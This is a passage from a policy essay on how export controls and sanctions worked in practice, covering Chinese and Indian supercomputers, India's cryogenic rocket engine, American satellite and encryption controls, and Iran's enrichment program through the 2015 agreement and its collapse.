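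The Chinese program that appeared to replace Intel in 16 months was much older than that. The same developers had completed another supercomputer in 2011 using an earlier chip from the same family. Feldman thinks the ban probably made no difference to the TaihuLight's schedule because the machine was already due to get Chinese processors. The TaihuLight also did not replace the Tianhe-2 upgrade that Washington had blocked. With the Intel chips, the Tianhe-2 would probably have reached about 100 petaflops well before the TaihuLight was ready. The ban therefore hurt one Chinese laboratory while another was about to deliver similar computing power.

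Earlier controls may have had more influence. James Lewis, a former American negotiator on export controls, argues in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* that attempts in the early 2000s to restrict China's access to fast processors encouraged it to build its own chip industry. This fits the timing, since the processor in the 2011 machine was already a third-generation design. But China's ambitions were older than those restrictions. The university that Washington listed in 2015 began building a machine modeled on the Cray-1 in 1978 and finished it in 1983.

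The TaihuLight's memory was a serious weakness. The machine had slightly less memory than a Japanese computer about a tenth as fast, and its processors lacked most of the usual fast on-chip storage. Programs that repeatedly fetch large amounts of data would have run well below the headline speed. Yet three of its scientific programs became finalists for a leading supercomputing prize, and two sustained 30 to 40 petaflops. Jack Dongarra, one of the compilers of the world ranking, concluded that it was "not just a stunt machine". According to Lafayette, in *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*, it still ranked 24th in the world in November 2025 with its original hardware.

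It is harder to say how much foreign technology remained in the supercomputer. Its operating system was based on Linux, and some observers suspected that the processor's design descended from the Alpha, an American chip of the 1990s. The developers did not disclose the manufacturing process. In April 2021 the United States added the Wuxi center and the Shanghai institute behind the processor to the Entity List (Federal Register 2021). The US government presumably thought that both still needed something American companies could withhold.

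### What the substitutes did to the danger

India's cryogenic rocket engine added almost nothing to its military strength. Liquid hydrogen boils away unless it is kept extremely cold, so a missile that uses it cannot be kept ready to fire. India already had long-range missiles with solid fuel, and it would make little sense to build an intercontinental missile around a cryogenic engine, as Ghoshal points out in *India's GSLV Mark III*. American officials worried more that India would learn how to integrate rocket stages, which is also useful for missiles. But ISRO was already developing a four-stage satellite launcher when it signed the Soviet deal.

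The computers did have military uses. A later version of PACE ran around the clock at the agency that designed India's fighter. India's main nuclear research center, which had developed the country's nuclear devices, built a parallel computer called ANUPAM, one of five Indian machines that Patnaik lists. In 1998 the US Energy Department concluded that India and Pakistan, having held nuclear tests that May, could make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programs. PARAM had reached roughly the bottom of that range by 1992. C-DAC said that no defense organization had a PARAM, but the defense and nuclear laboratories could build their own computers.

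The same study found that fast computers could help China's nuclear program the most, especially under a ban on testing. A simulation's accuracy depends on the test results behind it, and China had decades of them. This finding supports the American decision to try to slow work on the Tianhe-2. But the existing machine kept running and the TaihuLight soon surpassed it, so the military effect was probably a short delay for one group of users.

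The larger effect of substitution was on what suppliers could still refuse.

| Technology denied | Work before the refusal | Working substitute | What suppliers could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic engine know-how (India) | Studies from 1971, small engine tested by 1988 | 2014 | Very little |
| Cray supercomputers (India) | Small experiments | 1991 | Processors and chip manufacturing |
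| Intel processors (China) | Chinese-designed chips in use by 2011 | 2016 | Probably chipmaking equipment |

Only India's rocket engine nearly ended the supplier's leverage, and it took 20 years. With the computers, the leverage moved from the finished machine to its parts, and then to the means of making those parts, where it may be stronger. Lewis thinks that bans on selling chips backfire, but he believes that American, Japanese and Dutch limits on chipmaking equipment have set China back years.

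Suppliers also lost some ability to see what their customers were doing. Safeguards on an exported supercomputer could include round-the-clock surveillance and checks on its usage records. No foreign government could impose such terms on a PARAM or the TaihuLight. The loss was greater in India than in China, which did not allow American officials to check on exported computers until 1998 and often obstructed them afterwards.

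India also became a supplier. In 1991–92 C-DAC installed a PARAM at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow, according to C-DAC's *Success Stories*. CoCom still restricted computer sales to Moscow, but India was not a member.

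## What controls cost the supplier: American satellites and encryption

A supplier that denies a technology to one country can lose customers in others. In 1999 the United States tightened its controls on commercial satellites because of fears about China, and European satellite makers then took business from American ones. Critics of export controls have cited the case ever since. The American losses were real, but some of the best-known figures for them are too high, and the controls were only one cause.

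### From a rocket crash to an arms law

The State Department had long licensed satellite exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for selling weapons abroad. The Commerce Department, which normally approved such exports, took over licensing for some commercial communications satellites in 1992 and the rest in 1996 (Burris, *Tilting at windmills*, 2010).

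From 1988, American companies could also launch satellites on Chinese rockets. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress required a presidential waiver for each launch. China still launched nine ITAR-controlled satellites before the 1996 change, according to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a critique from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed with a satellite built by the American company Loral. An insurance broker refused to cover further launches until the Chinese launch company explained the failure. The launch company set up a review committee with engineers from Loral, its American rival Hughes and European industry, but no American officials. The committee disputed the Chinese explanation, pointed to two other possible faults and recommended more tests. The *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*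 (2007), by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Commerce, reports that the Pentagon later concluded this advice very likely led China to the real fault. Satellite launchers share much of their technology with long-range missiles, so the advice may also have helped China's missile program.

Hughes had given similar help after a failed launch in 1995. Neither company had a license for this work, and both later paid large fines. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled their case in March 2003 (Space Daily's *Boeing and Hughes Electronics Sign Consent Agreement With State Dept*).

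Some members of Congress blamed the looser Commerce rules. But Hoffner points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which a satellite license did not cover. The crash also happened before the 1996 transfer took effect, although Hoffner dates the crash after the transfer. Congress nevertheless passed a defense act in October 1998 that returned all commercial satellites and their parts to ITAR from March 15, 1999.

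The act also addressed launch advice directly by requiring the Pentagon to monitor technical discussions, at the exporter's expense, whenever an American satellite went to a launch site outside NATO and other close allies. This was a much narrower measure than licensing every satellite part as a weapon. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) reports that the Pentagon monitored more than 100 launches between 2000 and 2010 and knew of no unauthorized transfers, though the Pentagon was judging its own program.

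### How one part brought a whole satellite under American control

Under ITAR, an American part stayed under American control even after a foreign company built it into something else, however little the part was worth. A European firm that used a single American circuit therefore needed the State Department's permission to send the finished satellite to another country, even for launch. As of 2012, no president had waived the ban on Chinese launches for a satellite licensed under the 1999 rules.

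The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods were looser. They normally let a foreign company resell a product without an American license if controlled American parts made up less than 25% of its value, so a $200 million European satellite could contain almost $50 million worth of these parts. According to the Departments of Defense and State, no other spacefaring country controlled the resale of foreign satellites that contained its parts.

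Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. This version of its Spacebus 4000 supposedly contained no parts controlled under ITAR, so a customer could launch it from China without US approval. The first one flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that China's bid to launch another satellite without American parts was perhaps 40% below Western bids.

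The "ITAR-free" label turned out to be wrong. In August 2013 Thales Alenia Space said that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. One supplier, Aeroflex, had shipped 100 custom circuits for the Spacebus 4000 between 2001 and 2003. Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges, with half of it suspended, according to SpaceNews. By then Thales had dropped the product line.

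Hoffner takes this as evidence that the ITAR-free satellite mattered less than its reputation suggests. But customers thought they were buying a satellite that Washington could not block, so the label could still have taken sales from American companies. Other European firms did replace American parts. The Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce describe a star tracker (a camera used to determine which way a satellite is pointing) that was redesigned with French components instead of American ones.

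### Three versions of the lost market share

Critics of the controls usually cite one of three figures for the fall in the American share of the satellite market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) gives a fall from 63% to 41%, repeating the 2007 study with slightly different years. Merton gives 73% to 25%, and The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* gives 83% to 50%. The table compares these figures with two other measures from the 2007 study.

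| American share | Years compared | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% to 41% | 1996–98 and 2002–05 | Revenue from commercial and government satellites | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 73% to 25% | 1995 and 2005 | "Global commercial satellite market" | Merton |
| 83% to 50% | Average before 1999, and some years after | Commercial communications satellites | The Space Review |
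| 84% to 65% | 1994–98 and 2002–06 | Commercial communications satellites launched | Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce |
| 72% to 62% | 1994–98 and 2002–06 | The same, in geostationary orbit only | Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce |

The 63% to 41% figure comes from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group whose members wanted looser rules. Its main weakness is that it includes government satellites. Government business made up 71% of satellite manufacturing revenue in 2005, according to SpaceNews. Governments often buy from their own country's firms, so a cut in American military orders would lower the American share even if exports did not change.

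Merton gives no source for the fall from 73% to 25%. Issue Number One cites the Aerospace Industries Association, another trade body, for a nearly identical fall, from 75% to 25%. It also reports that the association's members put their losses at $20.8 billion a year. That figure can't be right for satellite manufacturing, because the world's satellite makers together earned at most $12.4 billion in any year from 1996 to 2006. It may be a total for several years.

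Single years are also a poor basis for comparison because customers order so few large satellites. American companies won nine of the 12 orders for commercial communications satellites in 2004, or 75%. Their share was 63% in 2005 and 40% in 2006, according to Via Satellite's *Study* (2007). Published estimates of the American share for 2005 include 25%, 41% and 63%.

The Space Review's figures leave out government satellites, which makes the figures more relevant to export controls. But counts of commercial satellites from the late 1990s include Iridium and Globalstar, fleets of small satellites that American companies built. When such fleets are excluded, the American share of launches fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19. The remaining large satellites in geostationary orbit (above a fixed point on the equator) give the best measure of competition for ordinary customers.

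### How much of the fall the controls caused

Satellite makers usually record revenue at launch, about 20 to 30 months after the customer orders the satellite. Most satellites launched from 1999 to 2001 were therefore ordered before the new rules took effect. Yet the American share of revenue fell from 63% to 52% in those years, about half of the total decline. The rules could have affected those earlier orders only if customers anticipated them, as some may have.

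Figures for new orders support the critics better. The Satellite Industry Association said that the American share fell from a ten-year average of 75% to 45% in 2000, the first full year under the new rules. Flight International reported that European manufacturers won 16 orders that year and American manufacturers won 13. The fall came before the 2001 recession. But the American share was back at 75% in 2004 under the same rules, so the fall may partly have been chance.

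The telecom slump reduced orders for everyone, but it could have lowered the American share because it hit American companies harder. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its large fleet. The Space Review reports that American satellite makers' average revenue in 2001–2003 was 35% below its 1996–2000 level, but acknowledges that the slump and French policy may have contributed to the decline.

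European governments also favored their own companies. France owned part of Alcatel, and governments held shares in many of the operators that bought satellites. When the 2007 study asked American firms what made foreign products competitive, the most common write-in answer was "Buy European" or protectionism. But when asked about barriers to foreign sales, the firms named American export controls in 58% of answers and foreign preferences for domestic suppliers in 16%. These firms had an obvious interest in looser controls, as chipmakers do now. Still, European industrial policy predated the 1999 rules, so it explains steady European growth better than it explains a sudden change in 2000.

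Hoffner's best evidence is that the American share of revenue recovered while satellites were still under ITAR. It was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013. This shows that the controls did not doom the industry, but they may still have reduced its sales. The 2013 figure also has the same problems as the 2005 figure, because it depends on government contracts and on orders placed years earlier.

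Hoffner also asks why Europe did not invest more in the 1980s and early 1990s, when ITAR already applied. One likely answer is that the rules were less restrictive in practice. American satellites could then fly on Chinese rockets with a waiver, but none has done so since June 1999.

Individual orders give a more direct estimate of the cost. The Space Review found that by January 2006 no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the new rules. Chinese operators had instead placed at least six orders with European and Israeli companies, which cost American suppliers $1.5 billion to $3 billion. In 2003 the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. The Space Review put the total loss, including such cases, at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. About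 half of that was Chinese business, whereas the 1987 study of the cost of Cold War controls found most of the losses in friendly and neutral countries.

The 2007 study, based on a survey of 202 companies and business units, estimated lost foreign sales at $2.35 billion for 2003–2006. That was about 1% of the industry's revenue but 17% of its foreign sales. Fewer than 1% of ITAR applications were refused, and most of the loss came from slow processing. Approval for technical discussions with foreign customers took more than three months on average.

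It is therefore plausible that the controls cost American companies several billion dollars, but not that they cut the American share of the market from three-quarters to one-quarter. Small suppliers may have suffered more than these totals show, because the figures for finished satellites do not include the sales that American parts makers lost when European companies designed out their parts. One small supplier said in the survey that it was leaving the space business because the work was unprofitable and some foreign customers refused to buy equipment under ITAR.

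### Looser rules, except for China

In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 applications to export satellite parts to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and denied or returned 0.3%. The Defense and State Departments concluded that keeping ordinary satellites under ITAR put American manufacturers at a disadvantage with "no noticeable benefit to national security".

In the defense act for fiscal 2013, Congress let the president change the rules, and in November 2014 control of most commercial satellites and parts returned to the Commerce Department. The embargo on China remained. The 25% allowance for American content does not apply to exports to China, so a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector still needs an American license, which officials will normally refuse. Hoffner argues that the main market for ITAR-free satellites therefore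 remained as closed to American suppliers as before.

In October 2024 the US government removed license requirements for some spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and Britain. It also eased controls on parts going to more than 30 allied countries and proposed further exemptions, according to Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024).

In finished satellites, American firms regained more of the market than William Reinsch, a trade expert, expected when he called their lost share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Merton puts the recovered share at about 50% and credits policies on commercial space ventures rather than changes in export rules. American firms earned 47% of satellite manufacturing revenue in 2025 and built 83% of the commercially procured satellites launched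 that year, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026). Most of those were small satellites that SpaceX built for its own Starlink network, so the 83% is a poor measure of competition for foreign customers.

### China's rockets, satellites and space station

Loral and Hughes had already given their advice by the time the controls came. From late 1996, the Long March rockets flew for more than a decade without a launch failure. The American advice and China's own improvements in quality control may each have contributed. The ban on American satellites probably kept Chinese engineers from getting more such help. Nobody has shown that it slowed China's missile development, and James Lewis of CSIS writes that China is doing well in missiles without American help.

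China's space program grew quickly under the embargo. In 2010 China launched 15 rockets, one more than the United States. The Chinese rockets carried nine remote-sensing satellites, which can watch military targets, and five navigation satellites. China also developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Space Review says both countries were wary of American export rules.

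The Departments of Defense and State acknowledged these advances but concluded that China would progress even faster with legal access to American technology. This is plausible, since they found that China relied heavily on copying foreign designs. As an example of a control that worked, they cited China's recent attempt to buy a complete set of European imaging satellites, which American re-export rules blocked because the satellites contained American technology. China could still buy pictures from European, Canadian, Indian and American companies, but it did not gain control over when and where the satellites took them.

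The controls had two unwanted effects for the United States. Satellites built without American parts could be launched on Chinese rockets, which gave China's launch industry commercial business, money and practice. And when foreign companies stopped buying American parts, the United States learned less about what other countries were building. The Departments of Defense and State saw this loss of insight as a reason to loosen the rules.

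The damage to American military strength, which Schelling's test counts against controls, was probably small. The 2007 study found that the industry's sales grew by 44% between 2003 and 2006, mainly to domestic customers. Most companies were financially healthy, although some makers of important military components were struggling.

Congress also restricted scientific contact. The Wolf Amendment of 2011, named after Representative Frank Wolf, bars NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without special permission. China had planned its own space station since 1992, when it approved a crewed program with a station as the final stage. It launched a small test laboratory in September 2011, only months after the amendment, and completed a three-module station in 2022. Some critics suggest that exclusion drove China to build the station, but the amendment may only have strengthened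 China's determination to carry out an existing plan.

A space station adds little to a country's ability to fight, so the amendment probably affected danger mainly through its effect on contact and the flow of information between the two countries. China's civilian and military space programs are closely linked, so leaks were a reasonable concern. But joint projects would also have let American scientists and officials see more of China's work and get to know the people running it.

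### Encryption

Satellites are hard to copy. In the early 2000s five companies dominated the market, and their test facilities alone cost tens of millions of dollars. Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, is much easier to reproduce. Researchers had published many of the methods, and programmers in any country could turn them into a product.

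The United States controlled encryption as a munition until the end of 1996, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but the mass-market software they exported generally had to use keys of no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher broke one used by the Netscape web browser in eight days. There are about 300 trillion trillion times as many 128-bit keys.

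In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Lewis writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until Washington removed the controls. He gives no sales figures, and a count of products does not show how many people bought them. American companies still dominated the markets for web browsers and operating systems when the rules changed, so the displacement cannot have gone very far. But a government or criminal group that wanted strong encryption could get it from foreign suppliers.

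The US government moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996 and then allowed stronger keys in stages. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries after a single government review.

How much intelligence the controls preserved is still secret. They continued to weaken security after the rules ended, because software makers had built the weak export encryption into products that people kept using. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted this encryption, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using it.

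## Iran: sanctions and supply denial

A uranium enrichment plant is much harder to copy than encryption software. It needs thousands of precisely made machines, and some of the materials in them come from only a few countries, so governments that wanted to slow Iran's nuclear program had more to withhold. Beginning in the early 1980s, the United States persuaded other suppliers not to sell to Iran. It later won UN bans on Iran's nuclear purchases and then sanctioned the country's banks and oil.

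### Refused reactors and secret centrifuges

Before its 1979 revolution, Iran signed nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion with Western suppliers, who never fulfilled them. The new government cancelled the program and restarted it in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The Reagan administration then persuaded France and West Germany not to resume nuclear cooperation, which left two German power reactors at Bushehr unfinished. This policy covered even civilian plants under international inspection, and Einhorn and Samore (2002) call it a "virtual nuclear embargo" in *Heading Off Iran's Bomb*.

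The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) reports that Iranian officials later told inspectors why Iran had decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market. They said it had tried to get reactors from at least seven countries and failed. If this is true, the embargo helped push the program into secrecy. But Iran had little civilian need to enrich uranium, since it had no working power reactor, and its enemy Iraq was trying to build a bomb. Iran also ran a covert project to develop nuclear weapons in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. The embargo is probably a better explanation for Iran's secret purchases than for its interest in enrichment.

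In 1987 a middleman for the Khan network made Iran a handwritten, one-page offer. The IAEA (2006) reported that the offer included a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran said it took only drawings and some parts of two centrifuges, and that just three researchers worked on them until 1993. Between 1994 and 1996 the network delivered more parts, most of which Libya had originally ordered. These were enough for roughly 500 P-1 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*.

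The centrifuge parts the network sold Iran were poor, and to make up for this it gave Iran drawings of a better Pakistani machine, the P-2, at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Iran still could not build a reliable P-1 until the end of the decade, about 12 years after its first purchase. Export controls made parts harder to find, but Iran's tiny staff, working in secret, would have struggled anyway.

### American pressure on Russia and China

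Iran turned to Russia and China because Western suppliers were closed to it. In January 1995 Russia agreed to complete one reactor at Bushehr for $800 million. American officials soon discovered a secret protocol in which Russia's atomic energy ministry also promised a centrifuge plant. President Clinton protested to Boris Yeltsin that May, and Yeltsin cancelled the parts of the deal that could help Iran militarily.

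The refusal to supply Iran with a Russian centrifuge plant was probably the most valuable of the decade. Russia had run centrifuges on an industrial scale for many years, so its plant might have let Iran enrich uranium well before 2007, when Iran's own plant started. Inspections would not have removed the risk that local engineers would secretly build a second plant, which was also a risk with the French plant Pakistan wanted.

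In 1997 China promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran after two small projects. In return, the Clinton administration opened the way for American nuclear trade with China. A senior official told reporters at a White House (1997) briefing that the promise ruled out new projects "even under IAEA safeguards". The Washington Institute's *U.S. Policy and Chinese Proliferation to Iran* described the promise as less significant, because Iran's shortage of money had already kept Chinese help small. The administration also blocked China's sale of a conversion plant, which turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. According to the Congressional Research Service, China reportedly gave Iran the blueprints anyway. Iran opened its own conversion plant at Isfahan in 2004.

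Russian institutes kept offering Iran sensitive technology after 1995, including help with lasers for enrichment. Moscow stopped some of these deals when Washington complained. Russian officials argued that working with Iran let them watch its program and gave them help they could cut off if it cheated. Washington's total embargo gave it neither advantage.

In the summer of 2002, Einhorn and Samore warned that Iran might no longer need foreign help within a few years, and urged Russia to end all sensitive assistance immediately. That August an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz.

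### The parts Iran could not make

A centrifuge separates more uranium with a faster, longer rotor, the spinning tube that holds the gas. Faster rotors need stronger, lighter walls. Longer rotors bend and shake as they pass through certain speeds, so engineers join shorter tubes with bellows, flexible rings that absorb the movement. The table combines figures from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* with details from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2012). Output is in separative work units a year. Maraging steel is an unusually strong alloy.

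| Model | Rotor | Bellows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1, based on the P-1 | Aluminum | Maraging steel | About 0.8 |
| IR-2m, based on the P-2 | Carbon fiber | Maraging steel | About 4–5 |
| IR-4, based on the P-2 | Carbon fiber | Carbon fiber | Similar to the IR-2m |

Iran would need about 6,250 IR-1 centrifuges, but only 1,000 to 1,250 IR-2ms, to perform the roughly 5,000 units of separative work required for one bomb in a year.

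Shortages affected Iran's centrifuge designs. Pakistan's P-2 centrifuge had a steel rotor, but in 2002 an Iranian contractor concluded that Iran could not make maraging steel cylinders with bellows, so he built a shorter rotor from carbon fiber. He found most of what he needed in Iran, except bearings, oils and magnets. He bought 150 magnets abroad and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. Iranian buyers also looked abroad for vacuum pumps, which remove the air that would slow the rotor, and for inverters, valves and pressure gauges.

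By early 2012 Iran had installed more than 9,500 IR-1 centrifuges despite the sanctions, but it was far behind with its more advanced centrifuges. The UN panel thought Iran could not make the grade of carbon fiber it needed, and learned of an attempt to buy two tons of it. The panel acknowledged that flaws in design or manufacturing might also explain the delay. Maraging steel may have been another obstacle. Burkhard and Albright's *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* notes that Iran went years without making any IR-2ms, which led to speculation that it had run short of the steel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* found that Iran had more success evading controls on materials for the IR-4 and the newer IR-6.

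The controls therefore seem to have limited the type of centrifuge more than the number. In response, Iranian buyers also learned to hide their purchases better. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2014) examined 30 suspected cases and found only three items on the control lists. The rest fell just short of the controlled specifications, and governments had stopped them only because intelligence linked them to banned programs. The panel found that such links were becoming harder to detect.

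### UN bans, banks and oil

In July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. That December it banned sales of listed nuclear and missile goods to Iran. In 2007 and 2008 it added asset freezes and an arms export ban, and extended the sales ban to more dual-use goods. A fourth round in June 2010 restricted finance and shipping and barred Iran from investing in uranium mines abroad.

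Brazil and Turkey voted against the 2010 round of sanctions (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran*, 2010). They had just persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. When Western governments proposed a similar swap the previous autumn, that amount was about two-thirds of the 1,808 kilograms that the IAEA said Iran had produced. The IAEA (2010) estimated that Iran had produced 2,427 kilograms by May 2010, so the same shipment would have removed only about half.

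The heaviest economic sanctions came from the United States and the European Union rather than the UN. From 2012 the United States extended its controls to foreign banks, threatening to shut them out of its financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. Countries could win exemptions by steadily buying less Iranian oil. The European Union stopped buying it altogether in July 2012 and barred European insurers from covering the cargoes. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than one million in 2013.

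The next table lists IAEA figures alongside the main sanctions. The 2009 figures come from Albright and Shire's *IAEA Report on Iran* (2009). The 2011 total is calculated from the IAEA's (2011) list of cascades, or connected groups of centrifuges. The 2013 total is the sum of counts from The Express Tribune and two Arms Control Association publications, *The August IAEA Report on Iran* and *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013). For 2025, the centrifuge count comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025), and the total stockpile comes from Ynet's *Iran increased stockpile of uranium enriched to near weapons-grade levels* (2025).

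| Date | Installed centrifuges | Enriched uranium | Highest level | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 2,952 | Not yet measured | About 4% | First two UN rounds |
| June 2009 | 7,052 | 1,339 kg | Under 5% | Third UN round (2008) |
| May 2011 | About 8,800 | 3,135 kg (October 2010) | 20% | Fourth UN round (2010) |
| August 2013 | About 19,100 | 185.8 kg at 20%, and several tonnes below 5% | 20% | American and European oil sanctions (2012) |
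| January 2016 | About 6,100 | At most 300 kg | 3.67% | Most nuclear sanctions lifted |
| June 2025 | About 20,600 (February) | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% | 60% | American sanctions back since 2018 |

(The amounts for 2009 and 2010 are total production to date. Amounts before 2025 include the fluorine in uranium gas, about a third of its weight, while those for 2025 count only the uranium.)

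### Whether sanctions worked

Supporters of sanctions point to what happened from 2012 onward. In February 2012 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called the sanctions "painful and crippling", although Iranian officials had played them down a year earlier. The economy shrank for two years. In June 2013 voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief, and in November Iran accepted an interim deal. The IAEA (2014) confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5% and installing centrifuges. In return, Iran got back $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments.

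Critics note that the number of Iran's centrifuges increased more than sixfold between 2007 and 2013. They argue that pressure turned enrichment into a matter of national pride that no Iranian government could give up. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was still calling it a matter of national dignity in December 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran rejects post-strike nuclear inspections, accuses watchdog of bias* (2025). Negotiators have a reason to claim they cannot retreat, but Iran kept this position through years of heavy losses.

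Iran was somewhat less defiant than its number of centrifuges suggests. Only about 10,200 of the 19,100 were running in August 2013, and Iran may have installed some of the others so that it could give them up in negotiations. It was also keeping its stock of 20% enriched uranium below the 240 to 250 kilograms needed for one bomb. A shortage of parts would not explain that restraint, since Iran already had enough centrifuges to increase the stock.

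Both sides had also changed their terms by 2013. In 2005 Iran had offered European governments a plan that would begin with 3,000 centrifuges, but those governments wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely. The final agreement allowed more than 5,000. The oil sanctions probably made Iran willing to accept strict limits, and Western governments made a deal possible by letting it keep some enrichment. The UN purchasing bans deserve less credit for the talks, though they weakened Iran's bargaining position by slowing its work on better centrifuges.

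### What the 2015 agreement traded

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the other parties lifted or suspended most nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed the first cuts.

Iran could run no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years and had to put most of its other centrifuges in storage. For 15 years it could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%. It could keep 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but not use them to enrich uranium. It also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons.

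These limits lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to about a year, as a rough calculation shows. In 2013 Iran had enough low-enriched uranium that one bomb's worth needed only about 1,300 more units of enrichment work. Its 10,200 running centrifuges could do about 8,200 units a year, so the work would have taken about two months. Under the agreement, 5,060 centrifuges could do only about 4,000 units a year. A bomb's worth needed 5,000 units starting from natural uranium, and the permitted stockpile represented nearly 1,000 of those, which left about a year's work.

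Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and check that the centrifuges in storage stayed there. They also monitored uranium mills and the workshops that made rotors and bellows, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain to build a secret plant.

A new purchasing channel replaced the nuclear supply ban. A company that wanted to sell Iran a controlled vacuum pump, for example, applied through its own government to the Security Council. A working group of the agreement's members, including Iran, reviewed the sale, normally within 30 working days, and the seller's government could check how Iran used the pump. Any purchase of listed goods outside the channel was a violation, whatever Iran meant to do with them. The channel let Iran buy these goods legally and gave outsiders information about the kind of purchases that the ban had led Iran to hide.

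Opponents objected that the main limits would expire, that the agreement did not restrict missiles, and that Iran would spend the money on its allies' wars. There was some truth in the last objection. According to a commentary by Bozorgmehr Sharafedin for Iran International, former foreign minister Javad Zarif admitted that arms flights to Syria on the national airline increased sharply after the deal. The agreement reduced the danger from Iran's nuclear program but did not make Iran less hostile to its neighbors.

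### Withdrawal and Iran's response

President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits. The other members stayed, but most large European companies left Iran rather than risk their American business. Although European governments could keep their own sanctions lifted, they could not deliver the trade Iran had expected in return.

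Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about a year. Then it broke them in stages, giving the Europeans time between steps to offer some relief:

- July 2019: it exceeded the limits on the size and enrichment level of its stockpile.
- September 2019: it dropped the limits on centrifuge research.
- November 2019: it resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- January 2020: it gave up the limit on the number of centrifuges, which the United Nations (2020) described as the fifth and final step.
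- January 2021: it resumed enrichment to 20%.
- February 2021: it ended the agreement's extra inspections, as the IAEA reported.
- April 2021: it began enriching to 60%.

These steps had causes besides the American withdrawal. The last three followed the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and the move to 60% came days after sabotage at Natanz. Iran also turned down chances to return to the agreement. Negotiators were close to reviving it in the spring of 2022, according to SpaceWar, but did not finish. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later American president would withdraw, and President Biden could not bind his successors.

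Supply controls had delayed Iran's advanced centrifuges, but by February 2025 Iran had more than 13,000 of them, including 39 cascades of IR-2ms. On June 13, the day Israel began bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Euronews (2025). That was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026).

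By then, Iran's total stockpile was nearly 50 times what the agreement allowed. Critics had warned that the agreement's limits would expire, but those on the stockpile and enrichment level would have lasted until January 2031.

### The return of UN sanctions

The 2015 agreement included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. If any party to the agreement complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

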